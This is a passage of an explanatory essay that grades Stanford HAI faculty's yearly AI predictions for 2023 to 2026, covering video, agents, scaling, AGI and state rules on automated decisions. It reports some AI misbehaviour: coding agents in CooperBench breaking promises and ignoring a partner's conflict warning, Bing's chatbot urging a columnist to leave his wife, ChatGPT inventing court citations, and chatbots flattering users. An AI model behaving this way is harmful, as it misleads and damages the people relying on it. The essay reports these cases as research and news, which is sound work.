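# Stanford HAI's annual faculty predictions for AI, 2023–2026, and how they turned out

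## What are the Stanford HAI predictions, and how can they be graded?

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) studies artificial intelligence and its effects on society. Each December since 2022, it has published a short article in which some of its faculty and fellows say what they expect from AI in the coming year. The four articles so far, covering 2023 through 2026, contain 26 statements by 17 people. Most of these people are computer scientists or medical researchers, and the others include an economist, a law professor and a specialist in computer music. Their subjects include AI capabilities, regulation, fraud, and whether companies and hospitals would benefit from using AI.

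HAI opened in March 2019 and draws on all seven of Stanford's schools, from engineering to law and medicine, according to Stanford HAI's *About*. It is an advocate as well as an observer. Its stated mission includes the belief that AI should "augment rather than replace people", and it lobbies for things its members then write about. In 2019, for example, HAI proposed a national pool of AI resources for researchers, and in the article for 2024 its founding director, Fei-Fei Li, expressed hope for a bill in Congress with a similar aim.

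The predictions are easy to confuse with HAI's better-known AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on past developments in AI. AIhub's *Artificial intelligence in 2021* (2021) recommended the Index to readers "with an interest in statistics". The first edition came out in 2017, before HAI existed. In the 2025 edition, HAI counted 233 AI-related incidents during 2024, 56% more than the year before. That edition had drawn 467,851 website views and 114,497 downloads by September 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The Index doesn't depend on the December predictions, but its figures can help to check them.

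### The four articles

Shana Lynch, who writes for HAI's news site, compiles the articles. In the first, Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in 2023 in AI* (2022), she described the views of four professors in her own words, with quotations. In Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in AI in 2024* (2023), Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025* (2024) and Lynch's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (2025), the contributors give their predictions in their own words, each in one or a few paragraphs under a short heading. Lynch also identified a common theme in the eight entries for 2026, that an era of AI "evangelism" is giving way to one of evaluation. No contributor in any year attached a probability to a prediction or said what evidence would settle it.

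| Edition | Title | Published | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *What to Expect in 2023 in AI* | 14 December 2022 | 4: Chris Manning, Percy Liang, Fei-Fei Li, Russ Altman |
| 2024 | *What to Expect in AI in 2024* | 8 December 2023 | 7: Erik Brynjolfsson, James Landay, Russ Altman, Peter Norvig, Fei-Fei Li, Ge Wang, Jennifer King |
| 2025 | *Predictions for AI in 2025* | 23 December 2024 | 7: James Landay, Riana Pfefferkorn, Russ Altman, Dorottya Demszky, Nigam Shah, James Zou, Diyi Yang |
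| 2026 | *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* | 15 December 2025 | 8: James Landay, Russ Altman, Julian Nyarko, Angèle Christin, Curtis Langlotz, Erik Brynjolfsson, Nigam Shah, Diyi Yang |

Russ Altman, a bioengineer, is the only person in all four editions. Landay, a computer scientist who became HAI's director in 2026, is in three. Li, Brynjolfsson, Shah and Yang each appear twice, and the other eleven once. The series is a set of individual opinions, not a poll of Stanford's experts, and HAI doesn't explain in any of the articles how it picked the contributors. The choice affects which topics the predictions cover. For example, medicine is a major topic in the 2026 edition because three of its eight contributors work in the field.

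There seems to be no edition before the one for 2023. Stanford HAI's *Shana Lynch* page lists her December 2021 roundup of the year's most-read stories, with no predictions article near it. Stanford HAI's *News* page shows the first edition a year later, alongside year-end features on the biggest headlines and the most-watched videos. The predictions are probably best read as holiday-season journalism by well-informed people, and nobody involved promised a forecasting exercise.

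HAI does not appear to have checked its past predictions either. On the day the 2026 edition came out, Lynch published a look back at the year, Stanford HAI's *Most-Read* (2025), which ranks stories by readership and does not revisit the previous December's predictions. No outside scorecard has turned up. As of early December 2026 there was no sign of a 2027 edition, which means little because past editions came out between the 8th and the 23rd of the month.

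The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, grades its own predictions. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and a year later the report marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a line of justification. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% on hits alone or 57% if partials earn half credit. The report concedes that grading itself involves judgment and tells readers to view the partials "with appropriate suspicion".

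### From statements to verdicts

The State of AI Report can do this because every prediction in it includes a named event, a threshold or a deadline. HAI's contributors didn't write theirs this way, so a grader has to supply many of these details afterwards.

The predictions have to be graded claim by claim, because the entries differ so much in what they contain. Landay's entry for 2026 contains around ten separate claims, including that there would be no artificial general intelligence that year, that countries would push to depend less on foreign AI, that companies would report failed AI projects, and that copyright disputes would multiply. A single grade for the whole entry would hide which of these claims came true.

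Many of the claims are hopes or warnings, which can't turn out right or wrong as a forecast can. A forecast states that something will happen, a hope that it should, and a warning that it might and would be bad. Wang's entry for 2024 is nearly all hope. He wanted people to keep asking "the hard questions" about what they want from AI, and he wanted institutions to write guidelines during the year. His model was the academic publisher Springer, which in February 2023 allowed authors to draft articles with language models but refused to accept a model as a coauthor, reasoning that authors must be accountable. This is a reasonable argument about how to make policy early and revise it later. The entry's only forecast is that generative AI would embed itself further in work, play and communication, which is too vague to be proved wrong.

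Yang's entry for 2026 is similar. She describes a present problem, which is that chatbots flatter their users and people rely on them for companionship and mental health. She then writes that she "would like to see more work" on systems built around users' long-term well-being. She would not have been wrong if no such work had appeared in 2026. A year earlier she did make forecasts, including that researchers would produce more benchmarks that test people and AI working together.

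A gloomy prediction still counts as a forecast. In the 2023 edition Russ Altman said "I expect a hit parade of AI that's not ready for prime time", which is a forecast even though he plainly disliked the prospect. His remark in the same entry that he was worried about government paralysis is a warning. Hedged claims are harder to classify. Liang said for 2023 that "we may be getting to a point" where viewers could not tell a computer-made video from a human one. Read literally, a claim that something "may" happen can never be wrong, but most readers will have taken it as a forecast. It is fairest to grade whether the event happened and mention the hedge, because otherwise a good part of the series could never be marked wrong.

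A forecast in an article about a given year should be graded on whether it came true by 31 December of that year, even if the contributor only wrote "soon", as Langlotz did of a breakthrough for AI in medicine. The exception is when a contributor explicitly allowed more time. Norvig, writing about 2024, expected steps towards AI that handles several media but added that it would "take more than just one year", so a grader should not require the finished system by the end of 2024.

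With the claim, its type and its date fixed, five verdicts cover the cases:

- *Came true*: it happened by 31 December of the target year.
- *Partly came true*: some of what the contributor described happened by then, or it happened on a clearly smaller scale.
- *Came true late*: it happened, but after the deadline.
- *Did not come true*: it has not happened.
- *Cannot be graded*: no evidence could settle it, or none is available.

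For the 2026 edition every verdict is provisional until the year is over.

Late predictions get a separate verdict because, although they fail as one-year forecasts, the forecaster understood something that one who was simply wrong did not. The State of AI Report says its own misses have been about "Timing, more than direction". In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked that prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls.

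Even a careful tally rewards safe claims. Manning's forecast that foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) would keep improving in 2023 was unlikely to be wrong. As State of AI puts it, predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". Grading the HAI forecasts therefore means considering how daring they were as well as what percentage were correct.

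### Why there is no Brier score

Forecasting researchers have a standard way to reward daring and punish overconfidence, the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single forecast it is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all forecasts, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25.

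The newsletter Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), for example, gives a confidence level for every item, so a prediction at 90% "should be right nine times out of ten". In the first item, Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would exceed $500 billion in 2026. By February, the four companies other than Oracle already planned to spend about $650 billion in total, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) put analysts' consensus for the large American cloud companies at about $800 billion. The final accounts are not out yet, but Lee will almost certainly be right. If he is, his score on that item will be (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625, and if spending falls short, it will be (0.75 − 0)²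 = 0.5625.

If he had said 95%, he would have scored better this time, at 0.0025, but he would have scored 0.9025 if the outcome had gone the other way. This penalty for overconfidence makes the rule useful, because forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. When q is 0.75, announcing 75% gives an expected score of 0.1875, while announcing 100% gives 0.25, the same as announcing 50%.

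None of this works on the HAI predictions, because they don't state a probability, p. A grader could translate their words into numbers, but the score would depend mostly on the translation. For example, Landay wrote for 2024 that the United States was "probably not going to see major regulation". A correct forecast would score 0.09 if the grader read "probably" as 70%, but 0.01, nine times better, if the grader read it as 90%.

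The predictions also often fail to specify a measurable outcome. Landay forecast that investment in AI data centers would continue in 2026, which would be true at almost any sum. Lee's prediction on the same subject set a threshold of $500 billion. Such details are most of what makes a forecast gradable. Elsewhere in the newsletter's list, Lee forecast that the American economy would grow by less than 3.5%, and specified that growth would be measured from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, because fourth-quarter figures come too late for a year-end review.

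People can still argue about predictions that include numbers. One item in the list gives a 70% chance that an "anti-AI" political fundraising group will raise at least $20 million. In the comments on Understanding AI, a reader asked whether Public First, a group that favors AI safeguards, would qualify. The predictor said yes and admitted that "anti-AI" had been too glib. Another reader reported that somebody had opened play-money prediction markets on all 17 items, some with odds very different from the newsletter's. These disagreements were possible only because the writers had committed to specific claims and odds. Their 17 confidence levels add up to about 12.5, so before the year began, readers could see roughly how many predictions the writers expected to get right, but HAI's predictions don't allow that estimate.

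### A worked case: the GPU shortage of 2024

Russ Altman's entry for 2024 shows how much a verdict can depend on choices the contributor didn't make. He wrote, "I'm worried about a global shortage of availability of GPU processors", the graphics processing units that most AI models run on. He said that large companies were all trying to bring AI in-house, that there was already "a bit of a run" on the chips, and that the few firms making them, especially Nvidia, might be at capacity. He thought whole countries could miss out. He expected the shortage to put "huge pressure" on manufacturers to make more GPUs and on inventors to come up with cheaper alternatives, but he thought the low-power designs being developed at Stanford and elsewhere were far from the market.

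Russ Altman warned of a shortage, and strictly, a warning gets no verdict. But most readers would have thought he was predicting one, so it is worth checking how that prediction would have turned out.

One obvious measure is the lead time, the wait between ordering a chip and receiving it. In February 2024, UBS analysts put the wait for Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, at three to four months, down from eight to eleven months late in 2023. A grader who checked H100 lead times that spring would have seen the shortage easing and might have written *did not come true*. But the prediction clearly *came true* if the grader went by Nvidia's order book in the autumn. In October, after meetings with Nvidia's management, Morgan Stanley analysts reported that the company's next generation of chips, Blackwell, was sold out for the following twelve months.

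Both observations can be correct. The H100 had been shipping since 2022, so supply had had time to catch up with orders, while demand for Blackwell far exceeded supply. Another reason the date matters is that the run on GPUs had begun before Russ Altman wrote his prediction, so a grader who asked only whether there was a shortage at *some* point in 2024 could have said yes in January.

Neither measure is good evidence about the people he seemed most concerned for, those at the back of the queue. Stanford built and deployed its own GPU supercomputer, Marlowe, in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, so it was not among them. A rich university in California is poor evidence about a ministry or a laboratory in a country without that kind of budget, and a waiting time quoted to large customers is not much better.

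If the warning had to be graded, *partly came true* would be the most defensible verdict, because the most advanced chips were scarce but the shortage eased for those just below them. The accompanying forecast of "huge pressure" for more and cheaper chips *cannot be graded*, because pressure has no unit and buyers of expensive chips probably want cheaper ones every year.

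## Were they right about what AI would be able to do?

The contributors were broadly right about agents and too early about video. Their biggest mistake was James Landay's claim, made two years in a row, that large models were leveling off. His prediction that 2026 would bring no artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more defensible, though that depends on what counts as AGI.

### Video

In December 2022 Percy Liang told Stanford HAI that video would be a big focus in 2023. He expected progress with short clips first, because models struggle to keep a scene consistent over many frames. He also thought that viewers might lose the ability that year to tell whether a person or a computer had made a video.

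AI video generators didn't reach that point in 2023. Runway opened its Gen-2 model to the public that June, but it made only a few seconds of footage at a time, often with faces and hands that warped as they moved. The bigger releases came later. OpenAI previewed Sora, with clips of up to a minute, in February 2024 and released it that December. Google's Veo 3 added matching sound in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2 followed in September. In July 2025, an AI-made clip of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline, styled as night-time security footage, drew well over 100 million views on TikTok, and many viewers thought it was real.

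Landay, however, wrote in Lynch's article for 2026 that the AI videos of 2025 "weren't very good", although a student team in one of his classes had made one he liked. Four months later, Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, listed coherent and realistic video among the things AI still did poorly. So Liang's forecast *came true late*, and only for short clips. Even that verdict is a little generous, because a clip can more easily fool people scrolling past it than people looking for signs of AI.

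Landay predicted "big new multimodal models, particularly in video generation" for 2024. This *came true* about ten weeks later with the Sora preview. For 2026, he predicted that AI video would find real uses and take off. This *cannot be graded* because he didn't say how to measure taking off, and different measures, such as paying customers or hours of footage, might give different answers.

Peter Norvig was interested in video as training data for models. He told Stanford HAI for the 2024 edition that models had never had data from always-on cameras, which record whatever happens rather than what people choose to write down or photograph. He expected only "steps towards multimedia" in 2024. That *came true*. In May, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a single model that handled text, images and speech. He was also right that learning from video would take longer, since it was still on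 Lynch's list of weak points in April 2026.

### Agents that book and plan

Norvig also predicted that in 2024 agents would "get stuff done for you", for example by making reservations and planning trips. Until then, he said, a user typed something and the AI typed something back.

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a tool that let Claude operate a computer by viewing screenshots and moving the cursor. That December, in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, Landay said it could put a meeting on a calendar or help buy a plane ticket, but added that the first versions of such tools "weren't successful". OpenAI's Operator, which could book a restaurant table through a web browser, came out in January 2025, about three weeks after Norvig's deadline. Norvig's forecast *partly came true*, because the ability existed in 2024 but few people could have relied on it.

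For 2025, Landay predicted "a lot" of agents in research and industry, and this *came true*. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that agents' success rate rose from 12% to about 66% on OSWorld, which tests them on ordinary tasks in a real computer operating system. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work by typing commands, Lynch reported a rise from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by April 2026.

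### Agents in teams

Two contributors to the 2025 edition predicted that agents would work together. Russ Altman described a "general contractor" model that deals with the customer and passes parts of the problem to specialized models. James Zou predicted a "significant shift" from single models to teams of them, which he called "more reliable and effective than a single model".

Zou's example was his own Virtual Lab. In it, an AI agent acting as a professor leads a team of agents acting as scientists, such as a chemist and a biologist. A human researcher gives only high-level feedback. The team designed new nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and laboratory tests confirmed that they bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

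A much larger experiment shows in more detail how a lead agent can divide work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described how 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one Anthropic model, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To formalize a proof is to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step, here in a programming language called Lean. Anthropic's staff named one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers, and the work went roughly as follows:

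1. The agents received 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it.
2. The lead's instructions were to split the problem into parts and assign them to helpers, who could ask the lead about anything unclear.
3. Each helper worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.
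4. When an agent had a proof that Lean accepted, it submitted the proof to a shared repository, where a grading program checked it again.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier formalization, published in September 2026, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and used about three times as much model output. The new proof was also one-seventh as long. This comparison somewhat overstates the larger team's advantage, because it started with 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had already proved, and the lead had 59 milestones to follow and so did not have to work out the overall route.

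The earlier project's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of where the project stood and stopped collaborating effectively. The researchers fixed this by moving to a platform with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so any agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on.

Mathematicians and engineers at the company Axiom Math had a comparable success using dozens of agents. Their *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reported a complete formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The formalization took 24 days and runs to about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work turned up 34 noteworthy places where the published proof needed repair or a different argument, along with many smaller errors.

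These results are hard to reconcile with what Stanford's own researchers found. *CooperBench* (2026), by Hao Zhu, Diyi Yang and colleagues, tested pairs of coding agents on more than 650 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, and the two could message each other as they worked. The researchers then merged their changes and tested the result. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features.

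Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that letting the agents talk to each other made almost no difference. The agents sent repetitive status updates, left direct questions unanswered and broke promises. In one case, an agent warned its partner that the partner's planned edit would conflict with its own work. The partner acknowledged the warning but made the edit anyway. Yang, who contributed to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the predictions, concluded that the bottleneck was "social intelligence" rather than coding skill.

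The models' age may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from the late summer of 2025, a year before the formalization projects. But the way the work was organized probably matters more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argued that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result back, and do worse as equals with no clear hierarchy. Agents formalizing a proof can work much as Anthropic recommends, because a lemma has an exact statement and Lean accepts or rejects its proof. The CooperBench pairs were equals, and the researchers had picked tasks where the two agents' edits were likely to conflict.

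The size of the job matters too. One agent could do many of the CooperBench tasks alone, so a partner mostly added chances for confusion, but few people would give a single agent 15,000 pages of group theory. Researchers at Apple and Stanford also found that adding agents doesn't always help when nobody directs them, according to The Stack's *Multi-agent teams might not be better than a single good model*.

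Russ Altman's forecast about teams of AI agents came true. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic launched a research feature in which a lead agent sends other agents out to search. But he said only that we would "start seeing" such systems, and the Virtual Lab already existed when he said it. He was less accurate about the details. He imagined models with separate specialist training, but the Fermat team consisted of a thousand copies of the same model. His suggestions for where teams might appear first included health decisions and financial arrangements, but not programming.

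Zou's prediction of a shift to agent teams came true late. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) dates their arrival in Anthropic's widely used programming tool to February 2026, when users still had to switch the feature on. Zou's claim that teams are more reliable than single models holds for only some kinds of work.

### Asymptoting

In the 2025 edition, Landay said large models were "asymptoting", meaning that they were improving more and more slowly. He said companies were releasing them less often and the gains on many tasks were shrinking. He suspected that developers had used up most of the available data, and that synthetic data (text generated by AI) had not worked as well as some had hoped. He didn't expect an "AI winter", because the models were already useful. But he thought it would take "a lot more time", and major breakthroughs in architecture, before AI could do everything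 its boosters promised.

He used the word again in the 2026 edition. He wrote that developers seemed to have reached "peak data" because they were running out of data and much of what remained was of poor quality. He expected them to put more effort into smaller, better datasets, and noted that some smaller models were already outperforming huge ones.

The evidence from 2025 is heavily against the main claim. The first takeaway in Stanford HAI's 2026 Index begins, "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating". Landay sits on the Index's steering committee. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score rose from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in a year. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for exceptionally able school students.

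Benchmark scores can mislead because developers sometimes train their models for the test. The formalizations of 2026 are harder to dismiss. Most of that work was translating proofs that people had already found, but Axiom's project also produced a new result in group theory. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed two open problems in black hole physics among those its new models had solved before release.

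Landay's argument went wrong at the step from data to progress, because developers found a way to improve models without collecting ever more human writing. They trained "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, three days before the 2025 edition came out. These models still used the transformer, the architecture that language models had relied on for years, so the gains did not require the breakthrough Landay had in mind.

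He was closer to the truth about data. The Index found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns from a huge, general collection of data. Mixing synthetic and real data can make pre-training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better. Synthetic data does help in the later stages, when developers refine a model for particular skills. The research group Epoch AI has projected that developers could exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

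Landay was also right about some other things. Developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and more of the gains came from cleaning and selecting data, as he expected for 2026. The Index's main example is Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with about 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). HAI described its results as comparable on several benchmarks to those of Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion. That description slightly overstates Olmo's performance, since on a 2025 mathematics exam an Olmo 3 model scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%. The evidence is stronger in biology, where a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one nearly 200 times its size.

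Landay's forecast of asymptoting *did not come true* in 2025, and the provisional verdict for 2026 is the same. He wrote that large models "are improving slowly", and a reader who planned around that would have been badly surprised. The forecast is reasonably defensible if he meant only the old method of feeding ever more text to ever larger models. His forecast about smaller, better datasets *came true*.

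### No AGI in 2026

Landay called this his "biggest prediction" for 2026 but didn't define AGI. That is a little odd, because two years earlier he had predicted controversy over the question "what is AGI?"

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, did define AGI, as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of jobs. When he asked for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for twenty minutes' work a month, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students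 had written it, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

The model did less well on matters of taste. Mollick asked it to make a famously hard 1941 literature course fun, and its first attempt was accurate but joyless. It fixed such problems within minutes, but only after he pointed them out. He considered the model "almost" AGI.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work suggest the same conclusion. Its staff gave models tasks they do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the second round met the employee standard,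 including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Landay's prediction has therefore held so far if AGI must be as reliable as a competent employee. It has held more clearly if the definition includes physical work, because robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. If AGI requires only expert-level results in many unrelated fields, his prediction could reasonably be called wrong. The first two definitions seem closer to what most people mean by the term, so the provisional verdict is *came true*, though it was a closer call than Landay's confident wording suggested.

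### Data, medicine and scientific models

For 2023, Chris Manning expected "large efforts" to improve the quality of training data, and growth in sparse models, which need less computing power for their size. Both came true. In June 2023 the developers of Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, reported that web text alone could match or beat curated collections if it was filtered heavily enough and stripped of duplicates. That December the French company Mistral released a model with about 47 billion parameters that used only about 13 billion of them for each word or part of a word. Many leading open models have since adopted the same design.

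Curtis Langlotz predicted that medicine would "soon" have its own "ChatGPT moment". Developers of medical AI used to pay experts to label their training data, for example by marking each mammogram as benign or malignant. With self-supervised learning, a model learns from unlabeled data by predicting parts of it from other parts. Langlotz argued that this had made training far cheaper. He expected the moment to come when someone assembled enough high-quality patient data, which privacy rules make difficult. He especially hoped for tools that diagnose rare diseases.

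The provisional verdict is *did not come true*. The AI tools that spread fastest through hospitals write up notes from patient visits, which is useful but isn't what he described. Evidence for the rest is thin. A review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI found that only 5% used real clinical data.

One of Russ Altman's two forecasts about scientific models for 2026 was that researchers might learn whether "early fusion" or "late fusion" works better. An early-fusion model learns from all types of data at once, such as DNA, RNA and proteins. With late fusion, developers build a separate model for each type and join them afterwards. They can then replace the DNA model without rebuilding the others, but the models may not work well together. The success of small models in biology doesn't settle the question, because it is evidence about model size, not about how to combine types of data.

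He also expected more "archeology" of neural networks, meaning work to find out how a model reaches its predictions. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Scientists can then check whether a feature corresponds to something they recognize, such as part of a protein. Altman had just published a paper in this area, so he was forecasting more of something already under way. The two forecasts *cannot be graded* for now because he didn't say what would count as clarity about fusion or how much more archeology he expected.

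### What no edition foresaw

None of the 26 entries mentions mathematics, where AI has produced some of its most striking results, even though the 2026 edition came out five months after the Olympiad gold medal. None mentions reasoning models either, which did the most to disprove the forecast that progress would level off.

The contributors also missed AI's progress in cybersecurity. Lynch reported that agents solved 93% of the problems in one set of security tests, up from 15% in 2024. Several contributors worried about misuse, but they wrote about deepfakes, scams and cheating at school, and none mentioned that AI might become good at breaking into computers.

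## Were they right about regulation and misuse?

The contributors were mostly right about which governments would regulate AI, though several of those forecasts were easy. Jennifer King's prediction was the easiest in the series to check because it named two states and a deadline, and it came true about a year late. Deepfakes and AI-assisted scams spread as James Landay and Riana Pfefferkorn expected, but the election deepfakes of 2024 seem to have done less harm than Landay feared.

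### The right to opt out of automated decisions

King, a privacy and data policy fellow at HAI, predicted in December 2023 that by mid-2024 California and Colorado "will have adopted regulations addressing automated decision-making". She said both states would let people opt out when a company used AI to make a decision that significantly affected them, "such as in hiring or insurance".

Colorado had already done this through its privacy act and accompanying rules, which took effect on 1 July 2023, five months before King's entry came out. *Attorney General's Office files finalized Colorado Privacy Act rules* (2023) called the rules the first in the country to cover automated decisions under a general privacy law. Profiling, as the rules use the term, is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy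 Act Rules*, people can opt out of it when it contributes to a decision to grant or refuse a loan, housing, insurance, health care or certain other things.

So only the California half of the claim was a forecast. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*, California's privacy agency published a draft on 27 November 2023, eleven days before King's entry. The agency was still holding preliminary public sessions in May 2024 and didn't open the formal process until that November, though final rules by summer 2024 may have looked likely when King wrote. The dates below come from the Colorado Attorney General and from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* and *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers'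 Privacy* (2025).

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | Filed March 2023 | Adopted 24 July 2025 |
| Rules take effect | 1 July 2023 | 1 January 2026 |
| Businesses must comply on automated decisions | 1 July 2023 | 1 January 2027 |

King's forecast came true about 13 months late if adoption counts as fulfilling it, as her wording suggests. Californians won't have an enforceable right until two and a half years after her deadline.

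Each of her two examples turned out to apply in only one of the states. Colorado's privacy act doesn't protect people acting as job applicants, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)* explains, so it gives them no right to opt out of a hiring algorithm. California's rules cover hiring but not insurance decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan's (2026) comparison in *A view from DC*.

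King also asked whether people would have to read all the résumés if hundreds of job applicants opted out at once. In California, an employer will often be able to avoid this. The state's rules apply only to systems that make a decision without human involvement, so they don't cover an employer whose recruiter understands the system's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. Even with a fully automated tool, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Otherwise, the employer can instead let rejected applicants appeal to a person who can reverse the decision, so staff need to review only the cases of those who appeal.

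According to a fact sheet from the California Privacy Protection Agency, a March 2024 draft of California's rules would also have applied the requirements to "extensive profiling" and to the training of automated decision systems. The final requirements cover only significant decisions. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that it deleted the definition of "artificial intelligence" because the narrower text no longer needed one.

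Colorado passed a more ambitious AI law in May 2024 that would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

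According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the replacement instead requires companies to tell people when they use such technology in important decisions. Someone who gets an unfavorable decision can have wrong data corrected and ask a human to reconsider. The law does cover employment, so a rejected job applicant in Colorado will be able to request a human review, but not to opt out beforehand.

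Colorado's narrower statute is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit might delay it. The state's rules were still in draft in late October, when it held a hearing on them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations.

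### A rushed rollout and a slow government

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Russ Altman told Stanford HAI that 2023 would bring a "shocking rollout of AI way before it's mature or ready to go".

This *came true* within about two months. In February 2023, Google's first advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value in a day. The same month, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns. That spring, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down a chatbot that had given dieting advice. In June, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions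 ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers were partly to blame, since they could have looked the cases up.

Russ Altman also worried that "government paralysis" would prevent any meaningful regulation. One of his examples was a proposal to let San Francisco's police use potentially lethal robots, but the city's supervisors had reversed course on it about a week before HAI published his remarks. Congress passed no broad AI law in 2023, but on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that, by HAI's count, contained 150 requirements for federal agencies. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Altman's remark was a warning, so it gets no verdict, but "paralysis" describes Congress that year much better than the White House.

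### New developers and public computing

Fei-Fei Li expected more developers to enter the field in 2023, because venture capital was available and too many startups depended on models that others had built. This *came true*. Mistral in France and xAI in the United States were founded that year, and HAI's AI Index counted 149 new foundation models, more than twice as many as in 2022.

She also said that the federal government might put more money into computing power, for example through a national research cloud. Biden's order required the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of one, the National AI Research Resource, and the pilot opened on 24 January 2024. The forecast *came true late*, by less than a month. But the pilot mainly gave computing time to researchers and teachers, while Li had been talking about startups that couldn't get enough.

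For 2024, Li hoped Congress would pass the CREATE AI Act, which would have made the research resource permanent. The bill had sponsors from both parties and, in her words, "widespread support". Committees in both chambers approved versions of it, but neither chamber passed it before the session ended. This was a hope rather than a prediction, so it can't be counted as right or wrong.

### Brussels, Washington and the states

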